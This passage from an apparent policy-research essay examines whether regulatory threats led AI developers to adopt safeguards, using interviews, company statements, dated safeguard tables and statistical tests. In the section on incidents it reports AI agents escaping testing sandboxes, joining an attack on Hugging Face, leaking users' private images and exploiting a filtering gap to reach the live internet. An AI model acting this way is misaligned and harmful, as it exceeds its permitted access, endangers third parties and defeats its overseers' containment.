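An event study measures investors' beliefs, but only managers' beliefs can explain why a company adopted a safeguard. Traders in forecasting markets on SB 1047 may have known less than a company lobbyist who had spoken to the governor's staff, or may have judged the same facts more calmly. Managers could look up the market odds for free, but that doesn't show that anyone at a developer did.

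Stango's case is stronger because he also had some evidence about the managers. In December 1991, a few weeks after the Senate vote, the trade newspaper *American Banker* reported that the controversy had prompted more than a quarter of card issuers to seriously consider cutting their rates. Few of them would say publicly that the threat of regulation was the reason.

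## What companies and their staff said about expected regulation

AI developers' executives, lawyers and lobbyists, like the card issuers' managers, know better than any outsider what regulation their companies expected, but they also have the most reasons to misdescribe it.

### Interviews with practitioners

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, three researchers interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. They wanted to know what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI, a term they used mainly for fairness, ethics and algorithmic bias. Ten participants were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products.

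Fourteen of the 16 brought up legal compliance as a reason to act, but all 16 brought up the fear of bad publicity. Much of what they said about compliance concerned existing law. When participants talked about rules that didn't exist yet, they described three different responses:

- Prepare early. A participant at a large financial company said it already followed much stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed.
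- Show that self-regulation is enough. A participant at a large entertainment company said that if companies failed to act voluntarily, they would probably face stricter requirements, which might be harder to meet.
- Hold back. Another participant in finance saw the risk of conflict with later rules as a reason not to exceed the law.

The study quotes one person for each response, so it shows that all three occur but not how common they are. The two participants in finance, both at companies with more than 50,000 employees, drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. So even a perfect measure of the perceived threat might not predict whether a company adopts a safeguard. Five participants also said that regulation, real or imagined, had hampered responsible AI work. For example, restrictions on collecting data about race or gender make it harder to check whether a system treats groups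 fairly.

Probably none of the 16 participants worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which each had fewer than 1,000 employees in 2023. The only participants from companies with 100 to 1,000 employees worked in e-commerce and entertainment. The researchers withheld one participant's industry, but that person's company had more than 50,000 employees, so it could have been a company like Google or Microsoft.

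*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies, the latest from August 2025, and concludes that companies often respond to the prospect of regulation before anyone enforces it. They write internal policies, set aside money and create specialised jobs. This is good evidence that anticipatory compliance happens in AI. However, many of the examples involve European privacy law, which was already in force, or the EU's AI Act, which was well advanced. A company might respond differently to a California bill with an even chance of a veto.

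Most of the studies relied on what people told interviewers, and only two ran controlled experiments. Practitioners who had used the threat of regulation to win a budget may have overestimated how much that argument mattered to the executives who approved the money.

The review recommends that future research cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that few of the existing participants worked there. It also lists legal teams, policy staff and executives among the people researchers have neglected. These employees were the most likely to know what a developer expected from SB 1047.

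### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Because there are so few interviews from the leading developers, the best available testimony is what they wrote when they changed their safety frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped an implied commitment to pause development if the company couldn't keep a model's risks acceptably low.

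In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed three things, including "an anti-regulatory political climate". It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and that a company would struggle to meet the policy's strictest requirements alone. In 2023 it had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform new laws. It counted the laws in California and New York as successes, but said there had been little progress on safety at the federal level.

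Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, so a sudden realisation of this had not prompted the change. His main reason was that the old policy had design flaws. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause, so its staff felt pressure to conclude that the model hadn't.

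The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic lost hope of federal regulation gradually. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after the Trump administration turned against federal safety requirements. But he had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work mainly on the policy, so he might have proposed a rewrite under any president.

The lack of regulation also mattered to earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version, adopted in October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have urged the US government to regulate.

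Williams and Freund think the main justification for version 3.0 is that Anthropic would fall behind if it paused and its competitors didn't. They argue that a company with this problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened a promise about future ones.

The change could be forestalling in reverse, in which a company that no longer fears regulation drops a safeguard meant to prevent it, but a company that wants regulation would behave the same way. Its loss from regulation, L, is negative, and its safeguard is meant to make regulation more likely, so p₀ − p₁ is also negative. The product of the two is positive, and the earlier inequality still applies.

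Suppose, with invented numbers, that rules binding every developer would be worth $500 million to such a company, and that its promise to pause raises the chance of those rules from 20% to 24%. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, the promise is worth 0.9 × 0.04 × $500 million, or $18 million. If a hostile government means the promise raises the chance by only one percentage point, it is worth $4.5 million. A company that expected the promise to cost it $10 million would keep it only in the first case.

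Karnofsky's account of 2023 fits this second kind of company better. Before joining Anthropic, he helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if politicians wanted to act, and thought they might be the best anyone could get otherwise. Anthropic's announcement is therefore fairly good evidence that expectations about regulation affected a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the company was afraid of regulation.

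There is also a commercial explanation. Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft S-1 about three months later, and a promise to stop training new models could have put off investors.

### What other developers said

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by the time Williams and Freund wrote, but public explanations as detailed as Anthropic's are rare, and there seems to be none from Meta. The closest Google DeepMind has come is a remark by its chief executive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that he and Anthropic's chief executive both suggested that no developer could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. This means they thought a slowdown required regulation, but not necessarily that they thought regulation was likely.

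OpenAI describes its legal compliance and its voluntary practices in separate documents. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it will update this framework as legal requirements change. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

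This separation helps a researcher because only the safeguards that go beyond current law still need an explanation based on perceived threat. But each company decides for itself which of its practices go beyond the law, and a longer list makes the company look better.

On June 3, 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on access to new models, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* called for a national framework based on the states' frontier safety laws. OpenAI already has to comply with California's law, so its support for a similar federal one is weak evidence of how it would view a stricter law.

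Some changes have nonpolitical explanations. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), this followed an incident in which an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. Because the export controls on Anthropic's models had come two months earlier, a researcher who looked only at dates might attribute OpenAI's changes to the government.

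In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require outside audits, evaluators embedded in each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures, which include working with embedded evaluators, as first steps toward following these principles. This resembles anticipatory compliance, except that no legislature had adopted the proposed rules and the company wanted them.

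Amodei also gave a reason other than regulation for developers to adopt safeguards. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff could spread safeguards among developers even when no bill is pending.

### Why a company might misstate its reasons

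A company's explanation for a safeguard may depend on its audience. An executive justifying a $20 million testing programme to investors can say that a law will soon require it, and has reason to exaggerate how likely the law is to pass. The same executive gains more with legislators by calling the programme voluntary, because the company then gets credit for it.

A company that weakens a safeguard has a reason to blame politics, because that is more flattering than blaming commercial competition. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Regulation would have bound those competitors too, so Anthropic could truthfully attribute its decision either to competition or to the government's failure to regulate.

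Like politicians' nonbinding statements, a company's self-serving statements should change a researcher's mind very little. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a bill prompted a particular safeguard, and the company says it acted voluntarily. If companies say this 70% of the time when a bill was the cause and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate falls only to 34% under Bayes' rule. The estimate should change much more if the company instead says the bill was the cause. If companies say this 10% of the time when it is true and 2% of the time when it isn't, the estimate rises from 40% to 77%.

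By this standard, the most credible part of Karnofsky's post is his admission, embarrassing for his employer, that staff felt pressure to declare Anthropic's models free of dangerous capabilities. His denial that a loss of hope in regulation prompted the change deserves less weight, because it makes Anthropic look less like it gave up a principle when the politics became unfavorable.

### Ranking the testimony

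Private documents from the time of a decision are generally better evidence than public statements, and both are better than later recollections. A lobbyist who tells the chief executive in a private memo that a bill has a 30% chance of passing has little to gain by misleading her, and doesn't yet know the outcome. In a public statement about the same bill, the company is also trying to influence legislators. If the governor vetoes the bill, the lobbyist may sincerely remember two years later that he expected the veto all along.

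| Evidence, from strongest to weakest | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private document from the time | A lobbyist's memo on a bill's chances | The writer may want to persuade colleagues |
| Public statement from the time | Anthropic's announcement of February 2026 | The company chooses its reasons with an audience in mind |
| Later recollection | Karnofsky in 2026 on the aims of 2023 | Memory changes once the outcome is known |

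Interviews can belong in any of these rows. An anonymous interview about a pending bill is nearly as good evidence as a private memo, but even a frank interview about a bill that failed two years ago is a recollection.

Internal documents usually reach the public through lawsuits, former employees or leaks. None released so far seems to contain a leading developer's own estimate of a bill's chances, though such estimates may exist. The participant from the entertainment company in the 2023 interviews said that even a weak lawsuit could uncover embarrassing things if it reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. A company that worries about this may discuss a bill's chances only in meetings or with its lawyers, whose advice a court usually can't make it disclose.

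In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft suggests that Anthropic thought a federal law was plausible enough to prepare a bill, and it gives some idea of the regulatory burden the company was willing to accept.

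But although the public wasn't meant to see the draft, Anthropic wrote it for legislators, so it may have been an opening offer. Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices and that it left out some of what the company eventually wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, instead took it as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a weak compromise. Researchers should therefore consider a document's intended audience as well as its date.

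Karnofsky's post quotes METR's original introduction to these policies, which called them "a first step toward stricter evals-based rules and norms". This supports his recollection that he and METR wanted the policies to lead to regulation. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives wanted in 2023, because he didn't work there yet.

The policies themselves were also written at the time, so a researcher can use them without relying on anyone's memory. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A researcher could compare their statements about competitors and governments, as with the drafts of an S-1.

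### What a survey should ask

A survey could collect the estimates that companies don't publish. It should go to developers' policy staff, lawyers and lobbyists while a bill is still pending, and repeat the same questions every three months. Asking whether regulation was "an important factor" would be nearly useless, because almost anyone could agree. The questions should ask for the quantities in the forestalling inequality:

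- What is the chance that this bill becomes law by the end of next year?
- What would it cost your company over the following three years, and would your company rather it passed or failed?
- How much would the bill's chances change if your company adopted a particular safeguard now?
- What would that safeguard cost, after subtracting any benefits unrelated to regulation?
- Would your company adopt it this year if the bill had no chance of passing?

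The last question matters most because it is directly about whether the threat of regulation changes how a company behaves. It is also the hardest to answer honestly, since an employee may not want to admit that the company acts responsibly only under pressure.

Confidentiality would help, but it is hard to guarantee when only a handful of people at each developer could answer. In the 2023 study, the researchers didn't reveal which participant held which job and let all participants read a draft before submission. For a survey of developers, a university could hold the answers and publish only averages across companies until the legislative session had ended. Those averages would hide the differences between companies, so researchers would eventually need permission to publish each company's figures.

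A list experiment offers more protection because no participant has to say individually that their company was trying to forestall a law. Half the participants see four possible reasons for adopting a safeguard, such as customer demand, and report only how many applied at their company. The other half do the same with a fifth reason added, "to make a new law less likely". If the first group reports 2.1 reasons on average and the second reports 2.5, about 40% of participants think their company was trying to forestall a law.

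This method needs many people. If answers typically vary by about one reason, a survey with 50 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 39 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. Reducing the margin to 12 points would take about 500 people in each group, but most employees outside the policy and legal teams wouldn't know why their company had acted.

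## Matching the measures against the dates of safeguards

Until someone runs such a survey, researchers can test the regulatory explanation by comparing dates. If the threat of regulation led developers to adopt safeguards, they should have adopted more while measures of the threat were high, or soon afterwards. The test needs a list of safeguards and a rule for dating them.

### A dated list

A company often begins work on a safeguard, announces it and puts it into effect on three different dates. The first date is the most useful, because a bill that appeared after the work began can't have caused the work, though it may have sped it up. Companies seldom publish that date. The table lists 12 safeguards and two reversals, with dates mostly from company and government documents.

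| Safeguard or reversal | Work began | Announced | Took effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments by seven companies | Probably May 2023 | July 21, 2023 | Immediately, according to the White House |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Unknown | September 19, 2023 | September 19, 2023 |
| Six companies' safety policies for the British summit | Unknown | Late October 2023 | Varies |
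| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | By October 26, 2023 | December 18, 2023 | December 18, 2023, as a beta |
| Seoul commitments | Probably weeks before the summit | May 2024 | As each company published a framework |
| Anthropic's revised policy | Within the previous year | October 2024 | October 15, 2024 |
| OpenAI's revised framework | Unknown | April 2025 | April 2025, but its strictest level only in August 2026 |
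| OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council | Unknown | December 10, 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's pause in internal use of a new model | Unknown | July 20, 2026 | By July 20, 2026 |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Late July 2026 | August 18, 2026 | Late July 2026, for two weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 20, 2026 | September 25, 2026 | September 20 to October 1, 2026 |
| OpenAI's Control Room, a tool for stopping AI workloads | Unknown | November 9, 2026 | Unknown |
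| Reversal: Anthropic drops its implied commitment to pause | February 2025 | February 24, 2026 | February 24, 2026 |
| Disputed reversal: OpenAI disbands its preparedness team | Unknown | Press report, August 2026 | July 2026 |

OpenAI's first safety framework comes before or after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, signed on October 30, 2023, depending on which date a researcher uses. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, dated October 26, announced a team that would write a new policy on catastrophic risks. In an update for the British summit dated the same day, OpenAI (2023) described a framework that it was still developing. OpenAI (2023) published the framework on December 18. The publication date suggests that the order may have prompted the framework, but the October documents show that OpenAI was already at work before Biden signed the order. Even then the company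 could have been responding to the order, because the White House had said in July that one was coming.

For the first major revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, using the publication date makes the regulatory threat look too low. The revision took effect 16 days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Anthropic seems to have acted just after the threat fell. But *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the changes to a year of implementation and learning. If staff were working on them that summer, the bill was moving through the Assembly at the time.

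The order of events in 2026 depends just as much on the choice of dates. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the first training pause to late July, but OpenAI didn't announce it until August 18. In between, the White House reportedly finished its framework for government access to new models. Using the announcement date instead of the start date would therefore put the framework before the pause.

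A safeguard can also take effect long after a company publishes it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes Astra as the first model to reach that level. The rule probably burdened OpenAI little in the spring of 2025, when it applied to no model and there was little federal regulatory activity, and far more in the summer of 2026, when it applied to Astra.

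A company's behaviour may not change on the date of its pledge. Some pledges describe things that companies were already doing. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's note on the White House commitments, points out that the companies already tested their models before release. Other pledges promise more than the companies deliver. EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments* cites research that scored companies on 30 indicators of compliance with the White House commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple, which joined a year later, at 13%.

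Reversals belong in a separate series because they should become more common when the threat falls. Anthropic's reversal fits that pattern because it came two months after President Trump's order against state AI laws. OpenAI's reversal may not have happened. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's response that the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team within weeks of the export controls on Anthropic's models, when fear of regulation should have discouraged it from doing so.

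Seven of the 12 safeguards are OpenAI's alone and two are Anthropic's, so the list contains little information about Google DeepMind or Meta. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that 12 companies had published frameworks after the Seoul summit, and a fuller list would give separate dates for each company.

### What the measures showed in four periods

The table compares the measures of the threat across four periods with quite different American policies. For securities filings, it gives the latest annual reports that investors could read at the time.

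| Measure | Autumn 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bills that would bind developers | None close to passing | SB 1047 passes both chambers | Many new state bills, few of them aimed at developers | Illinois bill with yearly audits nears signature |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress, whole year | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| Federal executive | Biden's order on AI safety | Biden's order in force | Trump reverses course | Export controls on two Anthropic models |
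| S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk | 12% | 58% | 72% | – |
| Federal lobbying, $ million a quarter | 0.12, OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.44, OpenAI only | about 0.36, Anthropic only | 3.2, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI, Pew | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Forecasting markets | – | 23% chance that SB 1047 becomes law | – | 32% chance of a federal AI law in 2026, as of early that year |
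| Companies' own words | Anthropic hopes its policy will inform laws | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | An Anthropic executive begins pushing to change its policy | OpenAI calls a release delay requested by the government "bad news" |

The measures agree most closely in mid-2026, when executive action, lobbying and the companies' statements all indicate a serious threat. They disagree most in early 2025, when state bills and companies' warnings about AI were increasing but the new administration had turned against federal safety rules.

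SB 1047 barely shows up in the national measures for summer 2024. The bill appears in the state record, forecasting market odds and letters from the companies, but the Pew figure fell by a point. The pattern was reversed in autumn 2023, when there were many hearings, the president issued an order and public concern jumped, but no bill was close to passing and the two young developers did almost no lobbying.

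Lawyers writing about the White House commitments in 2023 gave their clients different impressions of the regulatory threat. Mondaq's *AI leaders commit to White House supported guidelines* said American legislators were "not close to enacting a national AI law". Crowell & Moring's *Private sector helps lead the way* said further government action "is sure to come". Both were right, since an executive order followed and a national law didn't. But a developer's executives could have formed different views of the threat depending on which lawyers they asked, and no index built from public records would show this.

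It is better to choose one main measure before looking at the safeguards than to average the rows. The stage-weighted bill index, with the added term for executive powers, is the best candidate because it can both rise and fall within a year. The other measures can serve as checks. The poll is nearly constant, so including it in an average would only dilute the other measures. Lobbying rises over the whole period because the young companies were growing, so it will correlate with anything else that grows, including the number of safeguards.

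### How easily chance could produce a match

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers adopted 12 safeguards over the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026, and that the threat was high in four of those quarters. If the threat had no influence on timing, each safeguard would have a 25% chance of falling in a high-threat quarter, and we would expect about three of the 12 to do so. The chance of six or more is

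sum over k from 6 to 12 of C(12, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(12−k) = 0.054

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k safeguards from 12. Six matches would therefore happen by luck about 5% of the time, which is roughly where researchers start to take a result seriously.

The real list also has 12 safeguards, so the same arithmetic applies. If the quarters from April to September in both 2024 and 2026 count as high-threat, because of SB 1047 and the federal government's actions, then four safeguards were announced in high-threat quarters: the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's three pauses. By chance alone, four or more would fall in those quarters 35% of the time.

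If the researcher gives more weight to hearings and presidential statements, and counts the second half of 2023 as high-threat instead of the two quarters of 2024, seven of the 12 safeguards fall in high-threat quarters. This would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time. The same list of safeguards therefore gives either no evidence or strong evidence, depending on which quarters are counted as high-threat, and reasonable people could choose either set. In the first version, moving just one date, that of Anthropic's revised policy, from October 2024 to the preceding summer, when its staff may have been writing it, raises the matches to five and lowers the probability from 35% to 16%.

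These calculations assume that the safeguards' dates are independent of one another, which is clearly false for autumn 2023. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), British officials asked several leading AI companies before the summit to outline their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names the six that published: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The summit was the deadline for all six. If the list had counted each company's policy separately, it would have had five more safeguards in autumn 2023, all from one request.

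To see how much this matters, suppose that four of the 12 safeguards in the invented example came out together for one summit. They must all fall in the same quarter, and there is a 25% chance that it is a high-threat one. If it is, only two of the other eight need to match to reach six, which has a 63% chance. If it isn't, six of the other eight need to match, which has a 0.4% chance. The overall probability is

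0.25 × 0.63 + 0.75 × 0.004 = 0.16

so a result that looked like a 5% coincidence is really a 16% one. The Seoul summit could be a more extreme case. If the companies that published frameworks afterwards were all keeping the same promise, a sample made up of those 12 frameworks would contain little more than one independent decision.

OpenAI's three pauses have a similar problem, because the same company made all three within about ten weeks, after related failures. Counting them as one event in the more favourable version of the real list leaves five matches out of ten and raises the probability from 1.4% to 8%.

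High-threat quarters also come in runs, because a bill that is serious in June is usually still serious in August. A researcher can allow for this by sliding the whole pattern of high and low quarters along the calendar, with quarters that drop off the end returning at the beginning. The researcher then checks how often a shifted pattern matches the safeguard dates at least as well as the true one. Four years of quarterly data allow only 16 positions, so even if the true position gives the best match, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

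### Incidents and other rival causes

OpenAI's training pauses are among the best-documented decisions on the list, and their documented causes aren't regulatory. Kahn reports that in July 2026 thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and that hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities as the reasons for slowing down afterwards, and doesn't mention legislation.

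The second pause followed another escape, on September 20. An agent in a search exercise, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filtering of a system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24 and attributed the model's limited internet access to a configuration error. OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, whose own safety argument had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

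Regulation could still have influenced how OpenAI responded. The escape explains why the company acted when it did, but not why it paused all its most capable models instead of only the affected run, or why it told the public within five days. That month senators were negotiating an AI safety bill, and Florida was trying to bar the company from developing new models without independent guardrails. Kahn notes that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents, all from before July 20. Comparing its responses is only useful if the company noticed similar escapes at the time they happened. If it did, and stopped only the affected runs when there was less regulatory pressure, the threat of regulation would be a plausible reason for the bigger response in September.

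Incidents also raise the threat of regulation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of the leading developers after their models escaped during testing. One escape can therefore lead to a safeguard and a bill in the same month without either causing the other. We can check for this by removing the safeguards that followed incidents and seeing whether the rest still match. Without the three pauses, the first version of the real list has one match out of nine, fewer than we would expect by chance. The second version has four out of nine, and a result at least that high would occur by chance 17% of the time.

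#### New models

A model's abilities can trigger a safeguard even if nothing has gone wrong. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone at the company used the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company that adopted such an expensive safeguard purely to forestall a law would have to believe that it made the law much less likely to pass.

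OpenAI may also have paused because of an earlier promise. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explains that the company's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If that promise led to the pause, a researcher should ask what prompted the promise and compare the threat with the date of the promise, not the date of the pause. The article adds that the EU's AI Act now requires a policy of this kind, so by 2026 having one was no longer simply voluntary for developers operating in Europe.

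OpenAI was also thinking about its models' abilities when it announced the Frontier Risk Council. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI made the announcement in the same month that Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and that order should have reduced the regulatory threat the company perceived.

#### Summits, imitation and customers

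A summit can prompt a company to publish on a date unrelated to any American bill. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported the company's progress on promises from the two earlier summits. OpenAI published it on February 7, 2025, less than three weeks after the Trump administration took office, because another summit was about to open in Paris. However, a government that hosts a summit may also be considering laws, so attending one can be a response to a threat of regulation.

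Developers also copy one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company published its policy partly because it would like every frontier developer to adopt a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first. If one company responds to a bill and three others copy it, a count of four safeguards overstates how many companies felt threatened. Counting only the first company to adopt each kind of safeguard avoids this, but also discards any companies that reached the same decision independently.

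Competition can discourage safeguards too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, reports that OpenAI says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A developer might therefore perceive a serious regulatory threat and still wait for a rival to adopt safeguards first.

Customers are less likely to have caused the pauses, since stopping training delays the products they are waiting for. But they would have wanted better security after OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, an incident Kahn also mentions. Sales contracts are rarely public, but they could show whether large customers began to demand particular controls before companies adopted them.

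A regression on 12 safeguards can't separate the effects of regulatory threat, incidents, new models, summits, imitation and customers. A researcher would do better to record every documented trigger for each safeguard, then examine how much regulatory threat helps explain the safeguards whose other triggers are weak.

### When company practice becomes law

Even when a safeguard and a regulatory threat match closely in time, the safeguard can have led to the threat. If a developer publishes a safety framework in March and legislators introduce a bill requiring such frameworks in June, the legislators may have copied the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that new legislation increasingly builds companies' frameworks into its reporting requirements. CSIS describes a process of "coevolution" in which companies, academics and civil society groups worked on several laws and voluntary codes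 at once, and many of the same people took part in more than one.

Companies have sometimes openly invited regulation. Mondaq quotes a description of the 2023 White House commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and notes that the companies meant to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. According to CSIS, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework as a model for legislators in 2025, while several states were debating their own bills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, uses the company's own security failures to argue that governments should set safety and security requirements for the whole industry.

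Governments can also influence companies without passing a law. The British government described its list of safety practices for the 2023 summit as a reference for companies writing their own policies, not as policy that anyone had to enact. One of its nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy five weeks before the list appeared. Officials may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, or Anthropic may have known what officials were going to ask for, and the publication dates are consistent with both explanations.

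A framework that becomes a template for a law may make that law both more likely and milder, which complicates any test of forestalling.

### Stronger tests

#### Leads and lags

A researcher can test for reverse causation by including both earlier and later values of the threat:

safeguards in quarter t = a + b × threat in quarter t−2 + c × threat in quarter t+2

If b is positive and c is close to zero, safeguards tend to follow the threat by about six months, as the regulatory explanation predicts. If c is positive, safeguards tend to come before the threat, which suggests that legislators are copying companies. A positive c isn't conclusive, though, because lobbyists may hear of a bill months before anyone introduces it.

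The researcher should choose the lag before looking at the data and allow different lags for different kinds of safeguard. OpenAI took at least 53 days to publish its first framework after announcing it. Anthropic's change of February 2026 took about a year from the first internal push. A training pause can begin the same day, so a two-quarter lag is reasonable for frameworks but not for pauses.

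Trying many lags and reporting the best one would produce false positives. Testing five lags for each of eight measures would mean 40 tests. If the tests were independent and the threat had no effect, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance threshold (1 − 0.95^40). Real tests would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

#### Safeguards that no bill required

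Another check compares safeguards that a pending bill would have required with safeguards that no bill would have required. Early compliance should make only the first kind more common, while incidents, new models and growing safety teams should make both more common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers adopt one required safeguard per quarter in calm periods and three when a bill looks serious. Over the same periods, the safeguards that no bill would have required rise from one to two. The estimated effect of the bill is

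(3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1 extra safeguard per quarter

A comparison without the second group would have put it at two.

This method works less well when companies adopt safeguards to forestall legislation. A company that wants legislators to trust it might adopt whatever safeguard is cheapest or most visible, whether or not the bill mentions it. Adoption of safeguards inside and outside the bill would then rise together, and the calculation would wrongly show no effect.

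#### Clause-by-clause matching

The most informative comparison is between the text of a safeguard and the bill pending while the company wrote it. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and voluntary frameworks, and found four obligations in all of them: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them. Finding these four in a company's policy therefore doesn't show which of the nine influenced it, or whether any did.

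Rare clauses are more useful. A researcher can borrow a formula from document search, which gives a term more weight if fewer documents contain it:

weight of a clause = ln(number of documents / number that contain the clause)

A clause that appears in all nine documents has a weight of ln(9/9), or zero. Protection of the model and model weights against theft appears in every document except Anthropic's proposal, so it gets ln(9/8), or 0.12. A "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely, seems to appear only in SB 1047, so it would get 2.2. If a developer had built a kill switch in the summer of 2024, that would be much better evidence of a response to the bill than another published framework.

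The method needs testing on a document with a clear legal purpose, such as OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026. OpenAI adopts California's legal definition of a frontier model there and explains which kinds of risk come from California's law and which from the EU's. A developer that wrote a policy because it feared a bill might borrow the bill's vocabulary in the same way.

Anthropic's first policy doesn't closely resemble the later American bills. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The current state bills that CSIS examined use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. Legislators may have taken the general idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, but not this definition.

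A safeguard that matches a distinctive clause in a bill may still have come from somewhere else. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while several later bills usually allow 15 days. CSIS notes that 72 hours is also a common deadline for reporting data breaches, so if a company adopted a 72-hour rule in mid-2024, its security staff might have chosen it without reading the bill.

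OpenAI announced its Control Room about two months after Senator John Kennedy proposed his kill-switch bill, and the company's *Safety* page describes the tool as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". Both the timing and the description are consistent with a response to the bill. But OpenAI had just had to halt its own training after an escape, which gave it a separate reason to want such a tool, so the dates alone can't show whether the bill prompted it. Internal design documents from before September would settle the question if they showed that engineers had started work on the tool before Kennedy announced his bill.

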